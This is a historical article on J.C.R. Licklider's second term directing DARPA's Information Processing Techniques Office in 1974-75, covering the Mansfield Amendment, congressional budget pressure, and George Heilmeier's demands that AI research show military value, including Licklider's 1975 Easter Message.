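# J.C.R. Licklider's second term as director of DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, 1974 to 1975

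## How the office came under pressure to show military value, 1962 to 1973

J.C.R. Licklider was an American psychologist and one of the most important patrons of computer science. He founded the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the Pentagon office that paid for most early American research on interactive computing and artificial intelligence (AI). He ran it from October 1962 to 1964 and again from about January 1974 to September 1975. In his second term he had to defend its AI research against demands for military results, above all from George Heilmeier, who took over IPTO's parent agency, DARPA, during that time. These demands began before Heilmeier arrived and developed mostly in the decade between Licklider's two terms.

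The office's parent agency was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA (ARPA until 1972). The Eisenhower administration created it in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. DARPA had no laboratories. By the early 1970s, its staff, which seldom exceeded a hundred people, was spending about $200 million a year on contracts with universities, companies and research institutes. The research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force handled most of the contracting. DARPA's director answered to the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (DDR&E), the Pentagon's senior research official.

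IPTO began with a surplus computer, a large machine that the Air Force had meant as a back-up for its SAGE air defence system but no longer wanted. Meanwhile, the System Development Corporation (SDC), which wrote much of the Air Force's software, was losing work. In June 1961 the Pentagon assigned both problems to DARPA as command and control research, the study of how commanders gather information and direct forces. Jack Ruina, then DARPA's director, recruited Licklider from the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman to run the research.

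### Licklider's first term

Licklider had a very general military argument. Most computers of the day worked in batches, so a user handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for a printout. He reasoned that no officer could direct a battle that way, and that better command and control would first require computers that people could use directly, at a screen or keyboard, while they were thinking. Ruina accepted this. Licklider then took every chance to get Pentagon officials to say "interactive computing" instead of "command and control", and by early 1964 the office had its new name.

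Licklider gave the fullest account of how he ran the office to the historians Aspray and Norberg (1988) in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*. He recalled a budget of about $14 million, at least half of it already promised to SDC. Budget figures from the time show $9 million for fiscal 1963, rising to $14 million by fiscal 1965, so he may have been remembering the later level. He thought the money would support about ten laboratories. He estimated that a group needed at least $300,000 a year to have a computer and people to run it, and he wanted one group to have well over a million. That group became Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which grew to about $3 million while SDC's share shrank. Other contracts went to Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California at Los Angeles.

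Licklider chose people first, asking researchers whom they respected and visiting laboratories to find the ablest people he could interest in the subject. He liked to have several groups near one another, as in the Boston area, because a laboratory working alone might get a result that nobody believed. Project MAC had to include AI, which most other military research offices were afraid to fund because they doubted they could defend it. Licklider also moved fast. DARPA issued an order and a military research office turned it into a contract, and in one case the whole process took two weeks.

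Licklider described Ruina's supervision as "a kind of benign neglect". Once Ruina was satisfied that Licklider knew what he was doing, he wanted only an occasional report on whether he was on track. Ruina also had missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests to worry about, both of which were far larger. Licklider told Aspray and Norberg about the Pentagon's wider demands: "I did not feel much pressure to make a military case for anything."

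He was speaking a quarter of a century later, about a period he had enjoyed, but other evidence from those years supports his account. DARPA's official statement of purpose for its university materials laboratories, a bigger programme than his, did not mention military needs. But his freedom was not complete. An official in the Defense Secretary's office tried to have a letter written against his programme, but the young man assigned to write it warned Licklider and let the matter drop. Some researchers would not put milestones in their proposals, and Licklider practically wrote those proposals himself. He said that soldiers, businessmen and scientists all needed the same computing in broad terms, but he conceded that their needs differed on particular tasks. A scientist working on speech wanted a machine that followed continuous talk, while an intelligence officer might want one that caught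 a few critical words. He thought that if he had stayed longer, he would have had to go beyond this general argument and be specific.

### Tighter money, before any amendment

By 1967 the Vietnam War was squeezing research budgets, the armed services were attacking DARPA inside the Pentagon, and many in the Pentagon thought the agency was too close to the universities. Eberhardt Rechtin, its director from 1967 to 1970, set out to make it useful to the services. He wanted to transfer $50 million to $60 million of work to them each year, about a quarter of DARPA's budget. He saw the materials laboratories, which held up to three years' funding in advance, as a "gravy train" that Congress would eventually discover. Their programme fell from about $27 million in fiscal 1967 to $4 million the next year.

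IPTO escaped this, and its budget rose under Rechtin from about $15 million to $25 million. John Foster, then the DDR&E, told the House Appropriations Committee that the office's university work was one of DARPA's main accomplishments because it trained computer scientists for the department and its contractors and had helped to produce systems that the department was using. This military justification was indirect, but in 1968 it was good enough. Nearly all the new money, however, went to two large construction projects, which were ILLIAC IV, a very fast computer with many processors working in parallel, and the ARPANET, a network joining computers at distant sites. The Pentagon's budget codes classed these projects as "6.2", exploratory development, and most of the older university work as "6.1", research.

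### What the Mansfield Amendment required

In August 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright introduced an amendment to the military procurement authorization bill for fiscal 1970. It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, who had prepared a similar text and was the most vocal defender of Fulbright's. Enacted as Section 203 of Public Law 91-121, it barred spending any money authorized by the Act on a research project or study that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

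A computing laboratory would find that test hard to meet if it were read strictly. A better programming language may help every branch of the armed forces and still have no apparent relationship to a specific operation of any of them. The strict wording lasted one year. Critics in the House objected that narrow readings of relevance were hurting basic research, and Section 204 of the fiscal 1971 law (Public Law 91-441) dropped the words "direct", "apparent" and "specific" and required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". Section 205 stated the sense of Congress that the country needed more government support for basic research and that a larger share of it should come through the National Science Foundation, the civilian science agency. The following year Congress left out the relevance test.

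| Fiscal year | Relationship to a military function or operation |
|---|---|
| 1970 | "direct and apparent", and to a "specific" function or operation |
| 1971 | "potential" |
| 1972 | no such clause |

DARPA lost no projects to the clause, even in its strict year. Congress let the Defense Department write its own criteria and report the results. The department found that about 4 per cent of its research projects failed to meet the criteria, and none of these were DARPA's. The clause did not forbid basic research or university research as such, or require a device or a delivery date. It was not aimed at DARPA in particular, although some of the agency's projects came up in the debate. Fulbright, apparently believing that the agency was studying a goat, cited its evaluation of the "Gama Goat", an off-road military vehicle, as a prime example of irrelevance.

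### What people did about it

The larger effect was on how officials behaved, though the evidence is mostly what former DARPA directors said a few years later. Rechtin, who had pushed military relevance harder than any director before him, called the amendment a disaster. He said programme officers became "extremely conservative" and stopped giving universities money for anything without an obvious use. Relevance had come to mean "a pretty strong application which any idiot can understand". He compared the change to a ratchet, because he thought repeal had not reversed it. A member of Congress could still ask why the Defense Department was paying for a given piece of work, and every official now expected the question. Austin Betts, the director in 1960, objected for a different reason. He said much basic research had proved useful to the military only because someone with military uses in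 mind was following it, and nobody could have shown the connection beforehand.

These men had all spent money on research and might be expected to regret a limit on it. Rechtin's account is also hard to weigh because people who worked under him thought he believed in the amendment. Stephen Lukasik, his deputy and then his successor from 1971 to 1974, gave the amendment less weight. He said money was already so short that DARPA had been applying strict tests of relevance long before Mansfield. He was clearly right about the timing, at least for the agency as a whole, since the cuts to the materials laboratories came two years before the amendment. It seems that tight budgets began the practice, and the law reinforced it and made it difficult to reverse.

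Lukasik also thought the habit was largely justified. He said that scientists had a right to free speech but not to the Defense Department's money, and that Congress could fund science through its science agency. In his view, the Pentagon could properly support basic research on problems that mattered greatly to defence but might rank ninth on a civilian agency's list. He admitted that an official who turned away people wanting to study plankton might later learn that plankton were the way to find submarines. He would have funded some of that work if he had had the money. His rule of thumb was to spend four dollars on exploratory development for every dollar on basic research.

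Pressure also came from the universities. In January 1970 students at the University of Illinois, where ILLIAC IV was to be installed, began to protest that the Defense Department would have two-thirds of the machine's time. Daniel Slotnick, who led the project, replied that if the Red Cross had offered him $30 million he "would not have messed with the DOD", and suggested that "technological fallout" from the work would probably satisfy the new law. His remarks annoyed DARPA and did not calm the students. The machine went to a NASA centre in California instead. Lukasik told Congress that NASA had simply made the better and cheaper bid, and there had been earlier complaints about management at Illinois. Even so, the quarrel left DARPA with little patience for researchers who accepted its funding while disavowing its purposes.

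### How Roberts sold the programme

Lawrence Roberts, who led the ARPANET's development, became IPTO's director in 1969 and had to get its budget through Congress under these conditions. In *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Norberg, 1989), he is unusually frank about how he did it.

Roberts had found that Congress seldom paid for a new idea but would usually continue and enlarge existing work. To start research on speech understanding, which aimed to make computers respond to spoken language, he first asked IPTO's principal investigators, who led its funded projects, whether five years' work might produce useful results. He then paid for the first contracts with AI money that Congress had already approved. At the next budget round he listed these contracts under their own heading, explained their value and asked for more money. The programme had a target vocabulary size and a demonstration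 date, which made it far easier to describe to a committee than a general grant to an AI laboratory.

Licklider had paid Project MAC up to three years ahead, which helped Roberts make his case for funding. Roberts could skip MAC's payments for a time, spend the money on new projects, and then show Congress a higher level of activity that needed funding. Big, visible machines such as ILLIAC IV also helped. Some of the investigators wanted ILLIAC IV cancelled and its money shared out, but Roberts believed that it brought in more from Congress than it cost.

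Roberts told Norberg that the Mansfield Amendment led him to present the work in terms of military needs and to put the growth into exploratory development while holding basic research roughly steady. When Norberg asked whether the AI and speech programmes really did support military roles, Roberts said, "More than they were before they were restated." The budget figures support his account of the growth. In fiscal 1971 IPTO had $16.2 million for research and $12.5 million for exploratory development; a year later exploratory development had $18.9 million, in a total approaching $35 million. Roberts remembered running the office at about $50 million, well above the congressional figures that Norberg put to him, and supposed that some budget category was missing from them.

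He did not regard this as deception. He argued that anything that improved computing would serve the armed forces as well as industry, and that even in Congress "everybody understood the game". But Congress refused Lukasik's proposal for research on faster tunnelling, because the benefit would go mainly to highways and other civilian works. Roberts also directed researchers' work. He told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions, because another 10 per cent improvement was not worth his money. He looked for work two or three years beyond what industry would fund on its own. But these were judgements about computing. By his own account, he had little interest in military systems and left the dealings with them to his staff. The military description was added afterwards, and any later director could take it literally and ask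 for the results.

Congress was meanwhile asking for more detail about DARPA's budget requests. In the early 1960s the agency's directors had requested a sum for each large programme and then answered questions. Lukasik's written submissions listed objectives, accomplishments and main contractors, sometimes for items of less than $1 million, and his staff went through three budget reviews a year to prepare them. To continue good projects on a flat budget, he also spent the agency's reserves, including the advance funding that universities held in its major programmes. Roberts left in 1973, and most of the reserves were gone by fiscal 1975.

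## Licklider's return and the programme of 1974

Roberts left IPTO to run Telenet, a company that Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) had set up to sell network services. BBN had built the ARPANET's switching computers. Kahn (1990), in *Robert E. Kahn Interview*, recalled that he began urging the firm to go into commercial networking in 1969, when he was one of its engineers on the project, and that it did nothing until 1972. Then an employee named Lee Talbert resigned, took some colleagues with him and founded a rival company, which was the first to ask the Federal Communications Commission for permission to offer a commercial network service. BBN set up Telenet in the summer of 1972 with Kahn's help. Kahn preferred research to business and suggested Roberts to run Telenet. BBN approached Roberts early in 1973. He announced in May that he would leave IPTO, and he left at the end of September.

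The move suited Roberts's views. He told Norberg that he had gone to Washington in 1966 partly because his research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was not reaching anybody, and he thought a company could at least have sold it. He also believed that people should stay in an office like IPTO for three to five years, before they stagnated, and he had been there for nearly seven.

Finding a successor was harder. Roberts had kept the staff to about four people, so there were few candidates inside the office. Kahn, who had joined in November 1972, was among the brightest people in the field, but Roberts said he would not have made him director under Lukasik. Roberts thought Kahn skipped so many steps in his arguments that no DARPA director of those years would have accepted them. David Russell, a colonel on the staff, was a manager whose technical background was in nuclear work. Recruiting from the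 laboratories had never been easy either. When Licklider looked for his own successor in 1964, he found that most of his colleagues preferred doing research with government money to staying in Washington to distribute it. By 1973 the job also came with a tighter budget and more reviews, which probably made recruiting harder.

In the end Licklider, the office's founder, returned as its director. He took leave from MIT, where he had directed Project MAC and spent much of his effort on finishing Multics, an overdue system that let many people use one computer at once. He meant to go back to the university.

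Accounts date the start of Licklider's second term to either October 1973 or January 1974. In *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Licklider, 2016), recorded by James Pelkey in 1988, he gave the years as either 1973 and 1974 or 1974 and 1975, and said he had forgotten which. Kahn is the better witness because he was in the office at the time and remembered the vacancy. He said that DARPA had only just named Licklider when Roberts left, and that Licklider "showed up to stay" in January 1974, after three or four months in which the office had no permanent director. Licklider was probably appointed in October and started work in January.

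### The office under Lukasik

Lukasik was a physicist who had joined DARPA in 1966 to run its research on detecting nuclear tests. He became deputy director the next year and was officially director from April 1971 to December 1974. Lukasik (2007) traced much of what he did to two orders that Foster had given Rechtin in 1967. Foster wanted DARPA to get its results to people outside the agency who would use them, and to stop acting as the Defense Department's own National Science Foundation. Lukasik had helped Rechtin carry out both orders and continued to follow them as director. He also held weekly meetings at which the office directors reported results to one another, partly so they would share what they knew and partly to encourage some competition.

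The ARPANET suited Lukasik's way of working. Licklider told Pelkey that Lukasik "had really come to know and love" the network and had got his office directors and programme managers to put their contractors on it, which allowed him "to do micro management on everybody's project". Lukasik remembered less compulsion. He said the other offices wanted to join because they noticed that he talked more to the offices already on the network. Either way, Lukasik watched Licklider's work much more closely than Ruina had.

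During his first term, Licklider and his colleagues had talked half jokingly of an "Intergalactic Network", because getting single computers to serve several users was already as much as they could manage. When he returned, the network was large and people relied on it. DARPA's seismologists used it to send readings from Norway and Montana to a data centre in Alexandria, Virginia. Lukasik recalled that the first 20 sites had included perhaps one military organization, but several more joined between 1972 and 1974 and paid for their own switching computers. Licklider thought that sometime between 1973 and 1975 the ARPANET was carrying as much traffic as AUTODIN, the Pentagon's message system. The ARPANET delivered a message in about two seconds, while AUTODIN took between two hours and two days. Some users still worried that urgent messages would have to wait their turn, so the office eventually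 added a priority scheme to reassure them.

IPTO's funding was less secure. Roberts told Norberg that the office's budget dipped for a few years after he left, as new directors came to DARPA and Licklider and others "had trouble selling things". Roberts knew he was a very good salesman, so he may have exaggerated their difficulty. He had also been able to draw on advance funding, and little of it was left by 1974.

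### Seven programmes and their goals

In April 1975 Licklider gave some of the office's leading researchers a list of its seven programmes. He included one goal for each programme from what he said was a longer list, and added a second goal for speech.

| Programme | Licklider's goal |
|---|---|
| Intelligent Systems | A system to guide maintenance workers with too little training through work on complex equipment |
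| Advanced Memory Technology | Ways to handle very large databases with duplicate copies at different sites |
| Image Understanding | Automatic interpretation of photographs |
| Climate Dynamics | The modelling and computing needed to judge how major human projects affect the climate |
| Software Technology | An end to excessive cost, delay and error in writing and maintaining software |
| Speech Processing | Communication with computers in natural, continuous speech; good-quality speech at 500 to 3,000 bits per second |
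| Integrated command, control and communications | A secure, coherent network like the ARPANET, with satellite and radio links, message services and databases |

Intelligent Systems included the AI research, a new project on intelligent terminals, and knowledge-based applications, which were programs built around a specialist's knowledge. The maintenance goal suited a military sponsor because the armed forces had a great deal of complicated equipment, and Licklider noted that the department spent more on operations and maintenance than on buying weapons. The task also resembled earlier AI work, since the medical diagnosis program MYCIN reasoned from symptoms to a likely cause and a remedy.

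His second goal for speech was secrecy. Encryption works on digital data, and ordinary digital telephony needed 64,000 bits per second, far more than many military channels could carry. If researchers could compress intelligible speech to a twentieth of that rate or less, soldiers could hold secure conversations over poor links. Licklider also wanted to send speech over packet networks such as the ARPANET. These networks cut a message into short blocks and send each one separately, so blocks that arrive late leave gaps in a conversation.

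The command and control programme had the clearest military use. Kahn was developing packet radio, which would extend the network to moving vehicles, and an Army group wanted the radios. Roberts had found it "always valuable to have a customer", for the work and for selling it. In 1967 Lukasik had looked up IPTO's original assignment in command and control. He supported networks because he concluded that a packet network might keep working after a nuclear attack aimed at the national leadership.

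In Software Technology, Licklider's main hope was automatic programming, in which a computer would write much of the program itself. He intended Image Understanding for satellite photographs. Most existing work dealt with coding, enhancing and restoring pictures, and he still had to make the case for a programme to interpret them. The memory programme was the most speculative. He called the stores he wanted "more desirable than gold". They were to hold 10 billion bits that a computer could reach in nanoseconds, a trillion in microseconds and a thousand trillion (about 125 terabytes) in milliseconds.

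The list is an imperfect guide to 1974. Licklider wrote it after Heilmeier had arrived and begun asking about applications, so he had good reason to choose goals that a defence official would like. Nearly all of the memory programme was new for fiscal 1976, which began in July 1975. Climate Dynamics was moving to the National Science Foundation, and Licklider considered its goal more or less met. Only three of the seven programmes, Intelligent Systems, Image Understanding and Advanced Memory Technology, counted as basic research.

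Even so, the list is far more specific than the military argument of his first term. By 1975 he could match every programme except climate to a job the armed forces needed done. He still expected new general methods to provide the solutions. A system that could interpret photographs would serve a geologist as well as an intelligence officer, and he did not propose to build it around one military user.

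### New work that ran into trouble

Licklider later said that in his second term he had "much less opportunity to initiate things", a remark quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. The clearest example is the research programme he proposed in management information science, the study of how organizations collect and use information to run themselves. It was never funded. *Creating the Needed Interface* attributes this to the changed climate in Congress, citing an interview with Kahn. This account is second-hand, and it leaves unclear whether a congressional committee refused the money or DARPA's managers dropped the idea because they expected a refusal.

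Kahn's experience makes the story plausible. He had come to DARPA to get away from networks and start a programme in flexible manufacturing, on which DARPA had planned to spend quite a lot. By the time he arrived, Congress had cancelled the programme, and Roberts asked him to take on the new network projects instead. A committee could easily regard both manufacturing and management as the business of civilian industry. With less spare money, Licklider would also have found it harder than Roberts had to start the work first and ask for its budget line later.

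Besides his difficulties with Congress and the Pentagon, Licklider had trouble with the British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, over a satellite link he wanted between the network and Britain. According to Licklider, its officials wanted DARPA to buy insurance on practically their whole plant in case the American switching computers caught fire. They feared most that somebody in Europe would telephone a British installation, get through to the Atlantic link and reach the United States without paying the toll. Licklider protested that this was only research, and that they could work out the rates if it succeeded.

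He had similar trouble extending the network to an American military base near Stuttgart, where a telephone monopoly's rules blocked one short link. He said the office needed the connection "in a desperate way" but could not get permission for the link, and that the network eventually reached the base by way of Italy "or something".

### Milestones and applications before Heilmeier

Licklider also blamed Lukasik for part of the change he found. He recalled that Lukasik had "a fixed idea" that every proposal must have milestones, and seemed to believe that more milestones made a better proposal. When a Stanford proposal whose ideas Licklider admired did not meet this requirement, DARPA made Stanford restructure it. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, told Telepolis that researchers objected because "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

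DARPA had also expected milestones in Licklider's first term, but they mattered more under Lukasik. He read the plans closely and followed projects over the network, so he was more likely to notice a missed milestone.

The shift towards applications is better documented, because Lukasik described it himself and was proud of it. He said that as long as an office called its work basic research, nobody outside would expect any output. So he asked IPTO and the other research offices to move some of what they knew "closer to things that people can understand", and set up new budget lines in exploratory development to pay for it. His main example from computing was speech understanding.

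In *Unpublished Autobiographical Essay of Steve Lukasik on His Accomplishments at ARPA*, Lukasik (2019) gave the speech-understanding programme a military origin. He wrote that on a visit to Lincoln Laboratory with Roberts in 1970, he challenged the researchers to make computers understand speech because the National Security Agency employed vast numbers of people to transcribe and translate the communications it monitored. Roberts remembered the programme as his own idea, and the two men may both be right about their own part in it. But if Lukasik's memory is sound, at least one of IPTO's AI projects was begun with an intelligence use in mind. He also recalled work on using AI to transcribe Morse code, which Heilmeier later included in his goals for the office.

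Lukasik could be as impatient with computer scientists as any later critic. In his essay he accused them of turning the original command and control assignment into computer science and "feathering their own nests". He counted among his achievements taking the ARPANET away from creators who "would have liked to research it forever" and giving it to people who would use it. He thought DARPA should start things and then move on, so he also negotiated the transfer of the Arecibo radio telescope and the materials laboratories to the National Science Foundation.

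These are recollections from decades later, but in April 1975 Licklider was already describing the front office's tendency to devalue basic research as "continued and accelerating". He was complaining about Heilmeier's demands and had every reason to present them as a break with the past, so the word "continued" is some evidence that the tendency was older. He also wrote that IPTO had been working hard to improve its weak links with the rest of the department before Heilmeier pressed it to go faster. The turn seems to have begun before Heilmeier, with Lukasik responsible for a good part of it.

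But Lukasik made an exception for AI. In a talk to IPTO's contractors, he drew a normal DARPA programme as a curve that rose, peaked and ended within five years. For AI he drew "a straight line without end". He believed that the main value of computers lay in extending human thought, and that this was worth funding indefinitely. He wrote this account around 2014, and hindsight may have influenced it, but it fits his record, since the AI laboratories kept their DARPA support throughout his time as director. In December 1974 he left for Xerox, and IPTO lost a DARPA director who was willing to fund AI without a deadline.

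## Heilmeier's demands and Licklider's Easter Message, early 1975

Lukasik's successor, George Heilmeier, was an electrical engineer best known for his part in inventing the liquid crystal display. In an interview with DARPA, *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), he remembered becoming director in late 1974, while Telepolis dates his appointment to January 1975. He stayed until the end of 1977.

Heilmeier had spent the 1960s at RCA's laboratories in Princeton, where he and his colleagues discovered four new ways of using a voltage to change how liquid crystals handle light. He admitted they had stumbled on these effects, but said they had known what they were looking for. They wanted a flat television screen that could run on integrated circuits, which ruled out anything needing thousands of volts. It also had to use little power, which ruled out anything that gave off its own light. His most important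 discovery therefore came from research aimed at a specific product, which probably influenced what he expected of other researchers.

Heilmeier thought RCA was developing the display too slowly, so he left for a fellowship in the Defense Secretary's office. Foster then kept him on at DDR&E as assistant director for electronics, physical sciences and computers. Heilmeier found that the three services were duplicating much of one another's electronics research, and he cut some of the waste by having their representatives meet monthly. Malcolm Currie, a later DDR&E, talked him into taking the DARPA job.

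### Heilmeier's case

DARPA's director had to sign an order before the agency could fund a project. Heilmeier said some of his predecessors had got out of the habit of reading these orders. He read every one, wrote comments on it and sent it back. If the person responsible replied that Heilmeier had not understood the work, he walked to that person's office to discuss it. He believed this made his staff think harder about their projects.

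Heilmeier also had trouble with some universities, though he stressed that it was far from all of them. He recalled a visitor who told him that his job was just to get researchers the money, without asking questions or holding them accountable for results. He answered this attitude by saying that DARPA funded ideas, not universities, and would take a good idea from "Succotash College" as readily as from a leading technical school. Licklider, by contrast, had chosen people first.

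Heilmeier complained that AI "wasn't contributing to national security". He thought some of the research was fine and some would take a very long time. He did not understand all of it, so he brought in people who could evaluate it. According to him, the researchers began by saying that their job was basic research and his was to find the money. He told them that they expected funding without proposals and wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress. He wanted to know what DARPA could do with the technology "now, not 20 years from now".

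He was speaking more than thirty years later, and he cannot have been literally right about the proposals, because under Lukasik DARPA had made Stanford restructure one to include milestones. His real grievance seems to have been that a director could not tell from the proposals what would count as success. Licklider had met the same problem in the 1960s, when he practically wrote some researchers' proposals himself.

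Heilmeier and his staff turned the questions they kept asking into a fixed list, which they called the catechism. Proposals had to answer it without jargon:

- What are you trying to do?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
- If it succeeds beyond your wildest dreams, how will it affect national security?
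- What are the risks, and how do you plan to reduce them?
- How long will it take, how much will it cost, and what are the midterm and final exams?

Heilmeier may not have settled on this wording by the spring of 1975. IndustryWeek's *1993 Tech Leader* (1993) dated the catechism to more than 17 years earlier, or 1976 at the latest. The list doesn't rule out basic research. A researcher could propose ten years' work, estimate its cost and explain what it would do for defence. The exams were the difficult part for an AI laboratory, because it had to say in advance what it would have achieved halfway through.

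Heilmeier also chose six goals on which to concentrate DARPA's effort, and called them silver bullets. By his definition, a silver bullet might give the armed forces a capability they had never had, about ten times the performance for the same price, or the same performance for less. After about four months as director he spent an afternoon going through all six with the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, who approved them. In the interview he described five:

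- an aircraft that radar could hardly detect
- a way to locate quiet submarines at long range
- high-energy lasers in space
- command and control systems that would adapt to the commander
- instruments to predict when an armoured vehicle would break down

### Easter Sunday

Licklider began his Easter Message on the evening of 30 March 1975 and added to it on the Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. He sent it on 2 April to thirteen researchers, including John McCarthy, Les Earnest and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford, Patrick Winston at MIT, and Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon University. He had raised the subject at a recent conference of principal investigators, but had since decided that the problem went deeper.

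Licklider (1975) complained that DARPA's front office was devaluing basic research. The front office wanted research done within the context of particular military problems, with a military "buyer" ready to take over each idea as soon as it was well formulated. Licklider said he strongly favoured helping with the Defense Department's pressing problems, but he saw the main hope in new methods and in far more advanced systems built on them.

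Licklider gave several examples. Heilmeier was pressing IPTO to "redirect" the universities' AI research towards real defence problems. The front office criticized the speech and image programmes because they were not tied to applications that the services would take over and support. In software, it wanted quick results and less work on fully automatic programming. It also tended to judge IPTO's programmes by asking for the opinions of the Pentagon offices that might eventually use the results.

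Licklider called Heilmeier "bright and energetic" and said he had given IPTO a lot of time. He attributed their disagreement to different "frames of reference". Licklider and his colleagues assumed that computers and communications were crucially important. They were also sure that computers that understood language would have profound military consequences, that packet networks would transform command and control, and that AI would allow satellite photographs to be interpreted automatically. Heilmeier took none of this for granted. He asked who in the department needed the work and was willing to "put up some money on it now". One of Licklider's colleagues said, "I think we are slowly holding our own with George."

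This was a fair description of the quarrel, but it also exposed a weakness in IPTO's position, because Heilmeier was asking for reasons and people accept an axiom without them.

The question was hardest to answer for AI. DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic research in the field over more than ten years, and Licklider thought it natural for any director to ask how this had improved national defence. He wrote that most people who were asked said "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO credited AI with programming techniques that were by then in general use, including the pushdown list, which stores items so that the last one in is the first one out, and interactive debugging, in which programmers find and correct errors while working at the machine. It also credited AI with a large part of time-sharing, the method Multics used to serve its users. IPTO added that some AI programs already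 matched human experts. Licklider named MYCIN, the medical program; DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules; and MACSYMA, which did algebra and calculus.

These were real achievements, and the programming techniques were useful to anyone who wrote software, including the armed forces. But the three expert programs dealt with medicine, chemistry and mathematics, so they showed what AI might do for defence rather than what it had done. Licklider knew that officials who asked about the payoff wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were. He thought they would have understood intelligent support systems, such as maintenance aids, but they were thinking mainly about weapons.

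Licklider had more immediate worries about money. DARPA had just reviewed IPTO's funding for fiscal 1976, and he expected it to withhold much of the basic research money. He cared less about the amount than about the reason. IPTO might still get the money if the front office was holding it in reserve in case Congress cut the budget, but basic research would lose it if the front office was moving it into definite applications.

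Licklider then described how IPTO was trying to fit its work to the silver bullets. It was "buying in" on a Feigenbaum project that applied AI to sonar, and was trying to establish that vehicle maintenance would need computers. He listed software as another silver bullet, so it may have been the sixth. He shared Heilmeier's goal for software, but saw automatic programming as the main hope for a fundamental solution. He said that a staff member on an important congressional committee seemed to oppose it, and that everyone else in power seemed to oppose anything that would not be finished while they were still in their jobs.

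He also set down what Heilmeier thought IPTO could do for the department:

- get computers to read Morse code through noise and other signals
- get them to pick out key words in a stream of speech
- develop speech-understanding systems, if the military had a clear use for them
- solve the department's software problem
- make a real contribution to command and control
- help DARPA's Tactical Technology Office with sonar

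Heilmeier's list was not fixed. He had been very cool towards speech understanding until a few days before, and Licklider noted that Heilmeier was still not fully convinced about packet communications but thought there might be something in them. The list had a good deal in common with Licklider's own goals for the seven programmes, which included speech, software and command and control, but it left out automatic interpretation of photographs and very large databases. The two men differed most obviously in how they framed the goals. Heilmeier asked for key words, which an intelligence officer could use without waiting for researchers to achieve the natural conversation with a computer that Licklider wanted.

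### The guidance on AI

On Monday 31 March Licklider and David Russell, the colonel on his staff, spent another hour and a half with Heilmeier and Alex Tachmindji, who was also in the front office. On Tuesday morning Licklider added what they had been told. DARPA no longer wanted to fund AI in what he called an "open-ended stream-of-research way". It wanted to redirect most of the research to testing how well AI could already serve real defence needs. Licklider and Russell were to ask other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to take over the basic research or at least pay a fairer share of it. DARPA would try to avoid damaging the field, but the change would go ahead. In the meantime, DARPA would extend some contracts by only about six months.

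Total funding for AI and its applications would stay level for the time being. It now had to pay for some applications too, so every dollar spent on them would come out of basic research unless another agency made up the difference. Heilmeier had not said how much money to shift to applications, but Licklider was sure that Heilmeier would set the amounts himself if IPTO did not change direction fast enough.

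The rest of the guidance shows fairly well that Heilmeier was objecting to research with no route to a user, and that new research could still win his support if it had one. The new project on intelligent terminals escaped the pressure, and its money did not count towards the level total, because IPTO had planned from the start how people would use the results. The work on very large databases also had a plan for passing on its results. The image programme had to find practical uses for its existing work. The most speculative memory research had no plan for passing on its results, and Licklider expected "philosophical problems" that might turn into funding problems.

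Licklider thought IPTO had reached a turning point. He could fight the redirection, try to contain it, or join it and steer it. He had been somewhere between fighting and containing it, but decided that neither would work inside DARPA. "It has to be either leave and fight or stay and join," he wrote. Leaving suddenly would do the programme great harm, and he feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone strongly committed to applications. He already planned to return to MIT in September, so he had only a few months to influence the change.

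### An engineering wing for IPTO

On Wednesday morning Licklider proposed a way to stay and join. IPTO would wholeheartedly accept the goal of getting new technology into use. It would still pursue major advances and spend little on small improvements, but it would put a much larger share of its money into moving the major advances out of the laboratory. He wanted to bring in industrial contractors, the military services' laboratories and perhaps one or two more research centres like MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The university groups would gain "an engineering arm, a marketplace, customers, users".

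His example was the spaghetti stack, a way of keeping several unfinished computations in memory so that a program can return to any of them. AI researchers used it in LISP, their main programming language. He hoped that with an engineering wing, such an idea would take three years instead of thirty to reach COBOL, a language for business and administrative programs.

The proposal conceded a good deal to Heilmeier. Licklider had already written that IPTO "is (and always has been) weak" in its connections with the rest of the department. Heilmeier had heard many complaints about this at DDR&E, and Licklider did not dispute them. He now added that basic science could not really get along "playing so much to itself", as IPTO's researchers were said to be doing and, he thought, probably were. Some contractors were looking for uses on their own initiative. In a position paper for an IPTO meeting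 in San Diego that March, Heart and Sher (1975) of BBN proposed using packets to replace much of the wiring between an aircraft's controls, instruments and sensors. They were still asking what the equipment would cost and who could first afford it, questions an engineering wing might have taken on.

Licklider expected each success to bring larger budgets for both basic research and applications, with most of the growth going to applications. He accepted that IPTO would first have to manage on a level or declining budget. Meanwhile, the new wing would compete for money with the laboratories it was meant to help, and IPTO no longer had much advance funding to ease the change.

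Licklider asked for reactions, and Newell sent a seven-page reply on 16 April (Newell, 1975, *E-mail from Allen Newell to J. C. R. Licklider*). The Feigenbaum Papers Collection's *Additions to Collection* lists it as a memo about Heilmeier. Sixteen years later, in Norberg's (1991) *An Interview with Allen Newell*, Newell recalled Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, especially research on speech recognition. Licklider had reported at Easter that Heilmeier was warming to speech research, so either the change did not last or Newell did not find it reassuring.

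### Where the two men disagreed

Both men wanted IPTO's work to help the armed forces, and by 2 April both wanted more of its money spent on applications. They differed more over who should decide what was valuable. Licklider trusted researchers and IPTO to see possibilities that military users could not yet imagine. He described the services and their contractors as "essentially the targets" of the software effort, people whose habits IPTO had to change. Heilmeier called the services his customers and said DARPA had to work on problems they considered important.

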